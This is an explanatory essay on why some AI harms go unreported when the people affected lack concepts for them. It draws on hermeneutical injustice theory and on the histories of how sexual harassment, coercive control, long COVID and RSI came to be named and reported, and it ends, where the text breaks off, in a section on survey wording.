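# Detecting AI harms that affected users lack the concepts to articulate

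## How a person can be harmed and have no words for it

Some people are harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system and feel that something is wrong, but have no concept with which to identify or describe it. Such harm is hard to detect because complaints forms and hotlines normally depend on people knowing what to complain about. The problem is older than AI, and philosophers discuss it mainly as hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means concerned with interpretation). This is Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong that people suffer when they cannot make sense of or communicate an important experience because unequal power has left gaps in shared concepts. Fricker set out the idea in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), and its best-known example comes from a university office in the 1970s.

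### Carmita Wood's unemployment claim

Carmita Wood was a 44-year-old mother of four who worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. The stress of fending off the professor's sexual advances made her physically ill, and she resigned (Baker, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, 2005). When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to explain why she had left, and the state denied her claim.

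Accounts differ over who called Wood's reasons for leaving her job "personal". In Fricker's account, which Falbo (2022) follows in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, Wood was at a loss for words, gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and lost her claim. But according to a press release from the time, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), the New York State Unemployment Service called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". The release also quotes Wood comparing pinching, leering and propositions at work to poor lighting and safety hazards. By then she seems to have been able to describe her experience, but she had the help of the activists who wrote the release, and it does not record what she put on her original claim.

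The discrepancy matters for detecting such harms. If Wood supplied the word "personal", the agency never received a report of what had happened to her. If the agency supplied it, officials did receive a report but filed it under a description that hid the harm.

Wood had taken her story to Cornell's Human Affairs Program, where Lin Farley taught a course on women and work. Farley's students had already been comparing the unwanted advances they had experienced at their summer jobs. Karen Sauvigné, who worked with Farley, later recalled that every woman in the group had had such an experience and that "none of us had ever told anyone before." The group soon settled on the term "sexual harassment" and called a public meeting.

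The transcript of that meeting, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), shows what it is like to feel a harm without recognising it. An eighteen-year-old named Louisa had served beer in a delicatessen, where drunken students jeered at her. She told the audience that she "didn't recognize it outright". She had decided that the job made her uptight, and left, so her employer would have had a record only of a resignation. Connie Korbel, who had held many jobs over ten or fifteen years, said she could not remember one without sexual harassment, and that she had realised this only while listening to the opening speaker.

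### Fricker's definition

Dougherty (2023), in *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, finds four conditions in Fricker's definition of hermeneutical injustice. The experience must be significant, and the wider society must lack an understanding of it. That lack must result from hermeneutical marginalisation, Fricker's name for a group having less than an equal part in making shared meanings. The lack must also amount to an injustice. A patient whose disease no doctor yet understands also lacks concepts, but if nobody's exclusion produced the gap, the patient has suffered bad luck rather than hermeneutical injustice.

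Oliveira's *Hermeneutic Injustices* restates the idea as a causal sequence. Because one group has less power than another, it has a smaller part in journalism, politics, academia and law, the professions through which, on Fricker's account, a society generates its shared meanings. The resulting concepts fit the experiences of the powerful better than those of everyone else. In Wood's case, women had little say in the legal and political decisions about what counts as a good reason for leaving a job. Fricker separates the primary harm, being unable to make oneself understood, from the secondary harms that follow, such as the lost benefit and the added anxiety.

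Fricker contrasts this with testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves (Delgado-Verges, 2026, *From Conceptual Lacuna to Conceptual Distortion*). A victim of testimonial injustice may have a clear account of events that the listener discounts. A new concept does little for this victim, who needs a fairer hearing. People who cannot yet say what happened need the concept first. Outsiders can easily confuse the two injustices because both can end in silence. One woman at the Ithaca meeting had kept quiet for about two years because she expected that no one would believe her. Another withheld her surname and her employer's name because the personnel office had threatened to sue her if she talked.

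### Three places where understanding can fail

Fricker's theory explains why a concept may be missing, but a person can also fail to benefit from a concept that exists. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, therefore divide the process into concept formation, uptake and application. They acknowledge that the real process is messier.

Formation is the step at which somebody identifies a concept and perhaps names it. A formation gap exists when this has not happened, and the usual illustration is Wood's predicament in Fricker's account. Uptake is the step at which one group's concept becomes available for everyone to use. An uptake gap exists when a group has the concept but institutions do not accept it, as with Wood's predicament in the press release's account. Milano and Prunkl find a present-day example in social media moderation, where platforms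 screen posts against rigid categories that the users affected by harmful material cannot add to or change.

Application is the step at which a person connects a shared concept with their own life. Milano and Prunkl take their main example from the television series *Sex Education*, in which a girl, Aimee, is sexually assaulted on a bus. The people around her know what sexual assault is, yet she brushes the episode aside until her friends notice a change in her and ask. A job applicant may likewise know that marking down women is discrimination but not suspect that it explains her own rejection. If the employer tells her that she lacked some qualification, she may accept this and look no further. Less convincingly, Milano and Prunkl also include girls who know that the pictures they see online are posed and filtered but feel inadequate anyway. Those girls may be applying the concept correctly,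 since an image can hurt even someone who knows how it was made.

Each gap leaves a different trace in the files of a complaints office.

| Gap | Where understanding fails | What the office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Formation gap | Nobody has the concept yet | Silence, or a vague report that staff put under "other" |
| Uptake gap | A group has the concept, but institutions do not accept it | A report that staff reject |
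| Application gap | People share the concept, but the affected person does not connect it with their own case | Silence, or a report under the wrong heading |

Rejected and misfiled reports survive on paper, where somebody can find them later. Silence is much harder to interpret, since it can come from a missing concept, from fear, or from the absence of any harm. A questionnaire that the Cornell programme gave to 185 women in 1975 suggests that silence and rejection often occur together. Nemy reported the results in the *New York Times* article *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*. More than 70 per cent of the women had experienced some form of harassment. About a third said they had ignored the behaviour or tried to pretend it was not happening, and in three-quarters of those cases it continued or got worse. Of the women who complained through official channels,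 more than half found that nobody acted. Some respondents had come to a public meeting about harassment, so the figures are a poor guide to how common it was among working women generally.

All three steps depend on what Milano and Prunkl call epistemic infrastructure, meaning the classes (such as Farley's seminar), libraries, friendships and online forums through which people share and compare experiences. Dougherty, who has volunteered at a domestic violence shelter, describes how an abuser can deliberately cut a victim off from it. In her example, a woman called Clare knows what domestic violence is and has seen advertisements for agencies that help. Her wife moves her across the country, away from family and friends, and grows angry whenever she tries to make new ones. Clare tells herself that she must have provoked the outbursts, and nobody is near enough to suggest otherwise. Dougherty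 concludes, against Fricker, that individuals as well as social structures can inflict hermeneutical injustice.

### Words that institutions ignore and words that mislead

Another criticism of Fricker is that the phrase "shared concepts" leaves unclear who shares them. Marginalised groups often already have adequate words. Gaile Pohlhaus coined the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for when people in dominant positions refuse to adopt those words. Kristie Dotson, whose work Falbo summarises alongside Pohlhaus's, calls it contributory injustice when such people keep using prejudiced concepts although better ones are available. Trystan Goetze explicitly distinguishes whether a concept exists from whether it is available to particular people in particular settings.

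Another of Fricker's examples shows why Goetze's distinction is useful. Wendy Sanford became depressed after the birth of her son in the 1960s and took this for a personal failing until she heard other mothers describe the same thing at a women's workshop. Falbo places the episode before the concept of postnatal depression emerged, whereas Dougherty says the concept already existed in limited social and medical circles but had not reached Sanford. On Dougherty's reading, someone only needed to share the existing concept with her group. If a regulator or an AI company has no category for a harm on its own list, that is therefore weak evidence that no category exists, because the people affected, or a specialist they have never met, may already have one.

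Falbo goes further, arguing that hermeneutical injustice can also result from an excess of concepts, when distorting ones crowd out an accurate one that is available. Most writers on the subject assume that it requires a gap, so that supplying the missing concept would end it. Falbo's example is an admired student athlete accused of rape. Everyone involved has the concept of rape, but people also picture a rapist as a stranger or a monster, which does not fit their picture of the athlete as a "golden boy". The philosopher Katharine Jenkins has made a related point about domestic abuse, which Dougherty takes up. A person who believes that abuse is always physical knows the word but understands it too narrowly, and may not recognise their own case as abuse.

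Testimony from the Ithaca meeting shows the same thing happening inside an institution. After Kate Harps, a secretary, stopped seeing her boss socially, he found fault with her typing, her clothes and her punctuality. A friend raised the matter with Cornell's director of personnel, who asked whether the boss was touching her, which he was not. By Harps's account, the director was interested only in physical harassment and did not recognize the abuse of power. A form with a box for "unwanted touching" would also have missed her case, and the resulting statistics would have shown no problem.

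Delgado-Verges argues that new concepts can also become distorted and then add to the injustice they were meant to relieve. Her examples are ideas from the neurodiversity movement, which treats conditions such as autism as natural variation, and from Mad Pride, which reclaims madness as an identity. Both movements produced these ideas to help people with psychiatric diagnoses understand themselves outside a medical framework. If she and Falbo are right, a harm can remain obscure even after it has a name, and the staff who sort complaints need to watch for reports that fit an existing category badly as well as those that fit none.

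### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law have asked why so few injuries reach a court. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces every dispute back to an experience that somebody at first did not perceive as injurious. Naming occurs when the person realises that the experience has injured them. Blaming follows when they attribute the injury to the fault of another person or an organisation and believe that something could be done about it. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists only when that party refuses the claim, wholly or in part.

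Asbestosis is an example of naming. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that after ten years they would have trouble breathing. They had been breathless all along, but the condition became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they began to regard it as a problem. Naming in this sense is a judgement about an experience and does not require a special term, although a term clearly helps.

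Citing earlier research, Felstiner and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes and that most are lost early, when people do not perceive an injury, blame nobody, or complain to friends rather than to the party at fault. They therefore doubted reforms that make the last stage easier, such as small claims courts and subsidised legal services. They suspected that these reforms mainly help people who have already got that far, and so may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce. Although this was a conjecture, it applies readily to AI. A shorter form for reporting AI harms, or a quicker reply, helps users who already know that something injured them and whom to hold responsible.

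They also identified an obstacle to studying the earliest stage. To learn why some shipyard workers know they are ill and others do not, a researcher has to distinguish those who are unaware of their illness from those who are healthy, but asking about symptoms is likely to change what the workers perceive.

### What AI adds

AI can interfere with both naming and blaming. Milano and Prunkl focus on algorithmic profiling, which means automatically inferring things about a person from personal data. Online services use it to decide what each user sees. Profiling interferes with naming through what they call epistemic fragmentation, in which people can find out little or nothing about what others are shown or who those others are. People in a seminar room all hear the same talk and know who else is listening, but a person watching a video that a platform recommended does not know who else received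 it or what other people received instead.

Milano and Prunkl's main illustration is job advertisements. Suppose a woman sees only advertisements for low-paid work. To recognise this as unfair treatment, she would have to know what men with similar qualifications see, which her screen doesn't show. She may wonder whether everyone gets the same advertisements, though Milano and Prunkl think people rarely do. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues found that setting a user's gender to female on Google's advertising settings page led to fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. The women concerned had the concept of sex discrimination but lacked the comparison they needed to see that it applied.

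Opacity hides the cause of a harm. People may not know that a system is profiling them, may not have access to the profile, or may not be able to interpret it. Milano and Prunkl cite an American health-care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. It used a year's medical costs as a stand-in for ill health, and Black patients had used less medical care because they had less access to it. The patients did not know that an algorithm was involved, so they could hardly have traced any harm to it. Scientists discovered the disparity while running routine statistical checks on a hospital's data.

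Profiling may also produce unfair treatment that no existing concept describes. Systems often group people by machine-generated similarities that do not match any familiar social group. Someone who loses out because they are in such a group cannot appeal to a category like sex or race, and does not know who else is in it.

A fair objection to calling this hermeneutical injustice is that Fricker's theory locates the wrong in excluding a particular group from making shared meanings, whereas personalisation isolates everybody, including the powerful. Milano and Prunkl answer that isolation mainly harms the groups who already suffer most from algorithmic discrimination, because it conceals that discrimination. They also concede that the internet has made it far easier for members of marginalised groups to find one another, and that anonymity can help people explore ideas. Their conceptual argument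 shows how isolation could prevent people from recognising harm, but they don't measure how often it does. The advertising and health-care cases fit the argument, since outside researchers found the problem rather than the people affected. Milano and Prunkl discuss feeds, search results, shops and news pages, but a private conversation with a chatbot fits their definition of fragmentation equally well, because no other user can see it.

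### Harms that nobody feels

The woman in the job-advertisement example might sense that something is off. She might equally feel nothing, because she never saw the better advertisement and has no reason to miss it. Mark Wood's *Faceless harms* (2026) defines faceless harms as injuries to a person's lifetime wellbeing that the person never consciously experiences. His examples include damage to reputation from doxxing (the publication of someone's private details online) and the opportunities people lose when algorithms sort them. He argues that research on crime and social harm is biased towards injuries that people experience. Victims of faceless harms do not seek help or organise, and the practices that harm them continue.

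The similar-sounding term "hermeneutic harm" refers to something quite different. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define it as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event. They imagine a highly qualified applicant whom an AI hiring system rejects. The personnel department can tell him only that the system weighed a huge number of data points. In another of their cases, a bank refuses a loan to a small-business owner and sends her the explanation as an enormous data file that she does not know how to open. Both people feel the harm acutely, but they could still complain that "a machine turned me down and nobody can tell me why," so an ordinary complaints channel can detect it. Hermeneutic harm does not require a missing concept, biased data or a malfunction, and a good explanation would sometimes relieve it.

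An unnamed harm falls between these cases. The person feels it, so a well-designed question or a patient reading of vague complaints might detect it. Reporting channels alone cannot detect an unfelt harm, because people only file a report when they have noticed something.

Other methods can detect such harm by comparing people with one another. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population in which a known dose of radiation will give 30 per cent of people cancer, but only 10 per cent know they are ill. We can tell from the difference that many people are ill without knowing it, even if we can't yet identify them. Datta's team, in effect, compared what an advertising system showed to men and to women, and the hospital study compared patients. Milano and Prunkl propose searchable archives of what platforms show to different audiences, so outsiders can make such comparisons routinely.

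Companies, researchers and watchdog groups also have sources of information specific to AI. AI incident databases collect events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, but they can contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Feedback signals are users' recorded reactions to a product, such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage, and users can provide them without identifying a harm. In red-teaming, people or programs probe an AI system for harmful behaviour, and they can start before the system has any users.

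## How new terms changed what people reported

When a harm gets a name, more people usually report it, and campaigners often take the rise as proof that people needed the name. Official counts rose for sexual harassment in the United States, coercive control in England and Wales, long COVID, and repetitive strain injury in Australia. In each case, people had compared experiences, someone had supplied a term, and an institution had adopted it. The Australian counts soon fell again, while doctors were still arguing about whether the injury existed.

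### Sexual harassment in the United States

Before 1975 women could describe unwanted advances at work, but the descriptions available to them got no results. Baker records that employers facing lawsuits called such grievances personal, trivial or a matter of "bad manners". Other women took the problem to organisations set up for other purposes. In August 1976 the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a new group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. Every group that replied had received calls about sexual coercion at work, but few had information to offer the callers and none had a programme for them.

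Lin Farley could find little written about women and work, so her Cornell students compared their own experiences. She concluded that every woman in the room had quit or lost at least one job because of men's behaviour. The speak-out of May 1975 repeated this on a larger scale, with about 275 women attending and about twenty testifying. The organisers kept the press out, asked the audience not to challenge any speaker's account, and taped the prepared testimony to create a permanent record. They also handed out questionnaires to address a lack of data. According to Working Women United's transcript, Farley told the meeting that "no hard data exists on this issue".

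Farley and her colleagues chose the term while preparing publicity for that meeting, but they did not use it consistently at first. Their April 1975 press release has "sexual exploitation" in its headline and uses "sexual harassment" only in the text, along with "sexual intimidation". Blakemore quotes Farley's later recollection that working women "immediately took up the phrase", though Farley is not a neutral witness. According to Baker, many feminist activists at first thought the issue unimportant.

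Courts were slower to recognize sexual harassment as discrimination. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts ruled on whether it violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids sex discrimination in employment, and five found that it did not. Appeals courts began to reverse those rulings in 1977. In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that receives complaints of job discrimination, issued guidelines treating sexual harassment as a violation, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1986.

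The best-known jump in complaints followed Anita Hill's testimony to the Senate in October 1991 that Clarence Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually harassed her. According to *Anita Hill's Legacy* (Smolowe, 1992), the EEOC logged 9,920 harassment complaints over the following year, 50 per cent more than in the year before.

Comparisons over longer periods need care because the counts may not cover the same charges. Gold, in *Sexual Harassment*, compares 6,883 charges in 1991 with 15,475 in 2001, an increase of over 120 per cent. But the EEOC's table for the later period includes charges filed with state and local agencies, which the 1991 figure may leave out. The table below therefore lists the series separately. Its figures for 1992 and 1995 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Sexual Harassment Cases Leveling Off*, and those from 2017 onwards come from a later EEOC count.

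| Fiscal year | Sexual harassment charges | Where people filed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6,883 | EEOC |
| 1992 | 10,532 | EEOC and state or local agencies |
| 1995 | 15,549 | EEOC and state or local agencies |
| 1997 | 15,889 | EEOC and state or local agencies |
| 2011 | 11,364 | EEOC and state or local agencies |
| 2017 | 6,696 | EEOC |
| 2018 | 7,609 | EEOC |
| 2021 | 5,581 | EEOC |

Charges in the combined series rose by 48 per cent between 1992 and 1995. The term had been coined at least seventeen years earlier, so its coining alone cannot explain the timing. There is no comparable count from the early 1970s against which to measure the term's first effects.

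### Whom the usual account leaves out

The philosopher Nora Berenstain objects that Fricker's version of this history ignores Black women, who had developed their own ways of talking about sexual harassment. BroadAgenda's *Listening to those who've been let down by language* (2023) summarises her point as white feminists having long overlooked these resources.

Baker's history supports her account. Three of the six women who brought the early federal cases, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were African American. The court ruled on Barnes's claim in August 1974, before Farley's students began comparing their summer jobs. Barnes and Williams both worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller initially complained of both race and sex discrimination. They knew that the law already treated racial harassment at work as discrimination,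 and they argued that it should treat sexual coercion the same way.

These women therefore had a workable concept before the term existed, but most of the judges they faced would not accept it. This was an uptake gap rather than a formation gap. In April 1976, Williams won the first ruling for a victim of sexual harassment under Title VII.

Working-class women, Black and white, broadened the concept of sexual harassment. Early activists and lawsuits concentrated on supervisors who demanded sex in exchange for a job or a promotion, which lawyers call quid pro quo harassment. Women entering construction and coal mining often faced harassment from male co-workers who wanted them gone. In 1977 the miner Frieda Myers won a $2,000 agreement from the Peabody Coal Company after male co-workers stripped her and covered her in grease. The Department of Labor adopted the first federal regulations against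 sex-based harassment at work the same year, following lawsuits and testimony by women in construction. The EEOC's later guidelines covered a hostile working environment as well as quid pro quo demands.

A count that used only the first activists' definition would have missed Myers. Wisconsin's 1978 statute, the first state law on the subject, was similarly narrow and covered only employers who made job benefits depend on sexual contact or intercourse. The law later widened, but some of the early focus on sexual conduct remained. In *The Sweep of Sexual Harassment Cases*, Juliano and Schwab (2001) coded nearly 650 federal court opinions from 1986 to 1995 and found that claims about hostile but non-sexual conduct were far less successful than claims about sexual conduct aimed at an individual.

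### Coercive control in England and Wales

British police traditionally dealt with domestic abuse one incident at a time. Officers would ask what had happened that night and whether anyone was hurt. According to *The words that do not exist* (Decressac, 2026), victims described monitored phones, withheld money and rules about clothing, but each sounded minor alone, and police recorded "no violence".

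Women compared such experiences in refuges and support groups. In the early 1980s a domestic abuse programme in Duluth, Minnesota, asked groups of women how their partners had treated them and summarised their answers in a diagram called the Power and Control Wheel. Physical and sexual violence form the rim, and tactics such as isolation, intimidation and control of money form the spokes. The American sociologist Evan Stark, who had long worked with abused women, developed the concept of coercive control in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. Others had used the phrase earlier, but Stark built a theory around it, in which the harm lies in a continuing pattern of domination and any single incident is only part of that pattern.

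Parliament adopted the idea in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which came into force that December. The offence requires repeated or continuous behaviour that has a serious effect on a partner or family member, but no single incident has to be a crime. The effect is serious if the victim fears, on at least two occasions, that violence will follow, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life.

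Police in England and Wales recorded about 4,200 of these offences in the year to March 2017, according to the Office for National Statistics. The figure rose to about 17,600 in the year to March 2019, 34,000 in the year to March 2021 and 45,300 in the year to March 2024. The years are only roughly comparable because some forces' returns have gaps, but the growth is too large for those gaps to explain.

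The growth is weak evidence of how common coercive control was. Recorded cases of a new offence start from zero and rise as officers learn when to use it. Police forces were also recording all kinds of crime more fully after inspectors reported in 2014 that they had been failing to record about a fifth of the offences reported to them. A further law widened the offence in 2023 to include former partners who live apart. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which includes abuse that victims never reported to the police, showed no comparable surge in domestic abuse. Most of the increase therefore probably came from victims and officers recognising and recording a pattern that already existed.

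### Long COVID

In early 2020, health authorities described most COVID-19 cases as mild and lasting about two weeks. People who were still breathless or exhausted after two months did not fit that description. Many also had no positive test to show a doctor, because hospitals were using most of the tests.

Patients found one another online, in groups such as the wellness collective Body Politic's Slack group. Some of its members designed their own survey and had published results from 640 respondents by May. That month Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid on Twitter. In *How and why patients made Long Covid*, Callard and Perego (2021) argue that Long Covid may be the first illness that patients created by finding one another on social media.

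Health institutions recognized the condition within months. The World Health Organization met patients' representatives in August 2020 and introduced diagnostic codes that autumn, though it called the illness "post COVID-19 condition". Britain had a national clinical guideline by December. By comparison, sexual harassment took eleven years to get from the Ithaca speak-out to the Supreme Court.

Doctors were slow to record long COVID after the condition was recognised. Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care*, searched the records of about 58 million patients and found the new codes in only about 23,300 by late April 2021. More than a quarter of general practices had never used them. In March of that year, a household survey by the Office for National Statistics had put the number of people in the United Kingdom with self-reported long COVID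 at 1.1 million. The survey covered the whole United Kingdom rather than just England, and it counted anyone who reported symptoms lasting more than four weeks, a looser standard than many doctors would apply. Even so, the codes had been available for months and doctors had used them for few patients.

The survey estimate reached about 1.9 million by March 2023. Part of the rise was real, because the virus had infected many more people in the meantime.

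### Repetitive strain injury in Australia

Australian process workers had complained of painful hands and arms for decades. Doctors diagnosed some with tenosynovitis, an inflammation of the sheath around a tendon, but many had pain without visible inflammation and so had no recognised condition to claim for. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, workers compared symptoms through trade unions and women's health centres. Many were migrant women on assembly lines, and office workers using new electronic keyboards soon joined them.

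In 1982 the National Health and Medical Research Council, Australia's main medical advisory body, published guidance on "repetition strain injuries", and unions, employers and compensation schemes took up the abbreviation RSI.

Telecom Australia, the national telephone company, received almost 4,000 reports of repetition strain injury in the five years to the end of 1985, according to Hocking (1987), in *Epidemiological aspects of "repetition strain injury" in Telecom Australia*. Reports rose steeply to a peak in 1984 and then declined. Over the five years, about 343 in every thousand telephonists reported the injury, compared with about 34 in every thousand telegraphists, although telegraphists did far more typing.

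Doctors drew opposite conclusions from such figures. Some believed that the pain came from damaged muscle or irritated nerves and that stress or poor equipment made some jobs worse than others. Others called RSI a form of mass hysteria that publicity and compensation had spread. In 1987 a jury in Victoria rejected a typist's claim against the federal government, and officials increasingly preferred the name "occupational overuse syndrome".

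We can't tell from the totals why reports fell. Employers had introduced rest breaks and better furniture, so fewer people may have been in pain. But workers had also seen newspapers and doctors ridicule the diagnosis, so people in pain may have stopped mentioning it.

The wording of the term probably made matters worse. "Repetition strain injury" implies that repetition caused the pain and that the body was injured. Once doctors had attacked both claims, it was easy to conclude that the pain was imaginary too. "Long COVID" implies only an infection and a long duration, so doctors can keep disputing the mechanism without denying that patients are ill.

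### Did the terms cause the rise?

A rise in reports after a new term appears has at least four possible explanations, each of which makes a prediction that the others do not. The term may have helped people recognise or describe what happened. A new law may have made reporting worthwhile. Publicity may have encouraged reports from people who already had the words. Or the harm itself may have become more common.

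| Possible cause | What else one would expect to see | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The term | People apply the name to experiences that they used to describe differently | Surveys that ask both what happened and what people call it; old records re-read under the new definition |
| A new law | Reports rise where the law applies and not elsewhere | Places that changed the law at different times |
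| Publicity | Reports rise suddenly after the event, including reports of old incidents | Weekly or monthly counts, with the date of each incident |
| More harm | More people experience the events, whether or not they report them | Repeated surveys with unchanged questions about events |

Surveys provide some evidence on whether complaints of sexual harassment rose because harassment became more common. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1995 study *Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* compared three surveys of federal workers. In 1980 and 1987, 42 per cent of women reported unwanted sexual attention in the preceding two years, and in 1994, 44 per cent did. Harassment complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose sharply in the early 1990s. If federal workers resemble the rest of the workforce, an increase in harassment was not the main reason.

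People's labels for the behaviour changed much more than their reports of experiencing it. In 1980, 42 per cent of men in the survey classed a co-worker's uninvited sexual jokes and remarks as sexual harassment, and by 1994, 64 per cent did. The Board warned that this shift might also have affected the number of experiences reported, because people who once dismissed a remark as rudeness might now report it. If so, the behaviour could have become modestly less common even though reports of it stayed nearly flat.

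Even so, only about 6 per cent of the federal workers who had experienced harassing behaviour took formal action, and half of those who did not said they had not thought it serious enough. Because so few incidents are reported, a small rise in people's willingness to complain can double an agency's caseload even if behaviour in the workplace stays the same.

A change in the law is harder to rule out as a cause. Within weeks of Hill's testimony, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which for the first time let victims of sexual harassment claim damages under Title VII. Yearly totals cannot separate the effects of two events so close together. The EEOC's *The 1990s* attributes the largest rise in charges in the agency's history to the new laws of that period, including one on disability. Yet that general rise had barely begun in the first year after the hearings. The agency received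 70,339 complaints of all kinds in fiscal 1992, slightly fewer than in 1988, and only 774 of them invoked the disability law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Complaints of Bias Climbed in '92, EEOC Says* (1992). Harassment complaints were rising much faster than the rest, which suggests that Hill's testimony, the new damages, or both contributed.

In California, harassment complaints to the state's own agency rose every year for more than a decade before dipping 3 per cent in 1996, according to a newspaper report that Juliano and Schwab cite. This growth began before Hill's testimony, though her testimony may have accelerated it.

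Complaints can also rise while harassment falls. Rosenfeld (2024), in *The Surprising Decline of Workplace Sexual Harassment Incidence in the U.S. Federal Workforce*, finds that the share of women in federal jobs who had experienced harassment in the previous two years fell by more than half between 1987 and 2016. For much of that period, complaints to the EEOC were higher than in 1987. Extrapolating to the whole country, he estimates that in 2016 more than 700 women experienced harassment at work for every complaint to the EEOC. This assumes that federal workers resemble other workers, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but even a much smaller one would make complaints a poor measure of harm.

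### Evidence from #MeToo

The #MeToo movement, which spread online in October 2017, is a better test of how publicity affects reporting because it began on a known date and reached many countries at once. In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2020) used police figures from 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They estimated that the movement increased reports of sexual crimes by 10 per cent in its first six months and that the effect lasted at least fifteen months.

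The study uses a triple-difference design, which combines three comparisons: reports before and after October 2017, sexual crimes and other crimes, and countries where the #MeToo movement was strong and those where it was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that reports of sexual crimes rise by 12 per cent in the strong-movement countries while reports of other crimes there rise by 3 per cent, a difference of 9 percentage points. If the same difference in the weak-movement countries is 2 points, the estimated effect of the movement is the remaining 7. A general improvement in police recording would not distort this estimate, because it would affect other crimes too. A worldwide trend in sexual crime would not distort it either, because it would also appear in the weak-movement countries. The estimate would still be wrong if something else had raised reports of sexual crimes in the strong-movement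 countries at the same time.

This leaves open whether more people were reporting or more crimes were happening. In a later version, Levy and Mattsson added survey data and concluded that victims had become more willing to report. They also found similar effects across racial and socioeconomic groups in the United States, contrary to the common criticism that the movement mainly helped privileged women.

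Gauthier, in *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, uses the delay between a crime and its report to separate changes in reporting from changes in crime. An increase in crime during 2018 cannot explain why victims come forward that year about assaults from 2016. Applying a statistical model of these delays to major American cities, he too finds that #MeToo made victims more likely to report. But he finds that reporting had already been rising before October 2017, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the movement's effect. He also estimates that the movement deterred some sex crimes. If so, the raw totals understate the change in victims' behaviour, because there were fewer crimes to report.

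Neither study shows what a new term does, because "rape" and "sexual assault" had been familiar terms for generations. #MeToo mainly showed people that they were not alone, and perhaps led them to expect that somebody would listen. It may also have helped some people recognise their own experience as assault for the first time. Reports can therefore rise substantially without new vocabulary, which makes it harder to credit new terms with the growth in the other cases. Workplace charges filed with the EEOC followed a similar course, rising by 13.6 per cent in the fiscal year after the hashtag spread and falling below their earlier level by 2020, when the pandemic had emptied many offices.

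The later growth in the numbers may have had other causes, so the case for new terms rests more on what people and institutions could do afterwards, which is visible in their procedures. Police could charge a pattern that they had previously filed as "no violence", and doctors had a code for patients whose illness was supposed to have ended.

### Five tests for a reporting system

The four histories suggest what a reporting system needs to notice a harm before its name is widely known. They are a biased sample, because each covers a harm whose name caught on, and nobody can study the harms that stayed unnamed. The following tests are therefore reasonable but unproven requirements.

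1. Can affected people compare experiences? The women who brought the first harassment lawsuits filed them separately, in different cities, and judges dismissed the problem as personal and isolated. It looked different once 275 women were in one hall. Long COVID patients and Australian workers also recognised a pattern by talking to one another. A complaints form that only staff can read prevents this. Comparison has its own risk, since sceptics about RSI argued that talk had spread the symptoms, so a system also needs some independent check on what people conclude together.

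2. Are accounts kept in people's own words? Summaries by staff tend to contain only what the existing categories have room for. "No violence" was an accurate answer to the question that police were asking, but it discarded the monitored phone and the withheld money. The organisers in Ithaca taped the testimony, so a reader fifty years later can still find things in it that they did not think to classify.

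3. Do questions and definitions describe events and not only labels? The federal surveys could follow harassment for decades because they asked about particular behaviours, even as people's idea of what counted as harassment widened. The description also has to be broad enough. Wisconsin's first statute described events precisely and still excluded most of what women in mines and on building sites were facing. The English offence does better by describing a pattern and its effects, without listing every tactic an abuser might use.

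4. Can a new category be added quickly, with affected people taking part? Speed matters because people go on being harmed while institutions deliberate, and long COVID shows that months can be enough. Participation matters because outsiders may draw the boundary in the wrong place, as the first activists did until blue-collar women widened it. Staff must then actually use the category, which more than a quarter of English general practices at first did not.

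5. Are old records re-read under it? This is back-coding, and it can recover cases from before the term existed. The rape crisis centres that answered the 1976 survey had been taking calls about sexual coercion at work for some time, and their logs, where they kept any, could have supplied the data that Farley was missing. Back-coding also helps with the question of cause. If a reader who applies one fixed definition finds as many cases in the old files as in the new ones, then the later rise came from labelling. But the method depends on the second test, because a file that contains only the words "personal reasons" gives a later reader nothing to reclassify.

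## Asking about events instead of labels

Complaint files cover only people who complained. In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a sample of people, whether or not anything has happened to them. If the sample is random, they can estimate how many people in the whole population have had an experience, including those who never reported it. Feldblum and Lipnic (2016), co-chairs of an EEOC task force, report in *Select Task Force on the Study of Harassment in the Workplace* that about 90 per cent of people who say they have experienced workplace harassment never take formal action.

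Like the complaints office, a survey can miss harm if it relies on people to name it. A woman who thinks of her boss's behaviour as a personality clash will answer no to "Have you been sexually harassed?", even if he harassed her. A behaviourally specific question avoids this by describing an event without naming the harm, for example "Has anyone at work kept asking you for a date after you said no?"

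### How much the wording changes

Feldblum and Lipnic found estimates ranging from 25 to 85 per cent for the share of women sexually harassed at work. Much of the variation came from how researchers worded the question and recruited respondents. In the table, a convenience sample means people who were easy to reach, such as student volunteers or the staff of one organisation.

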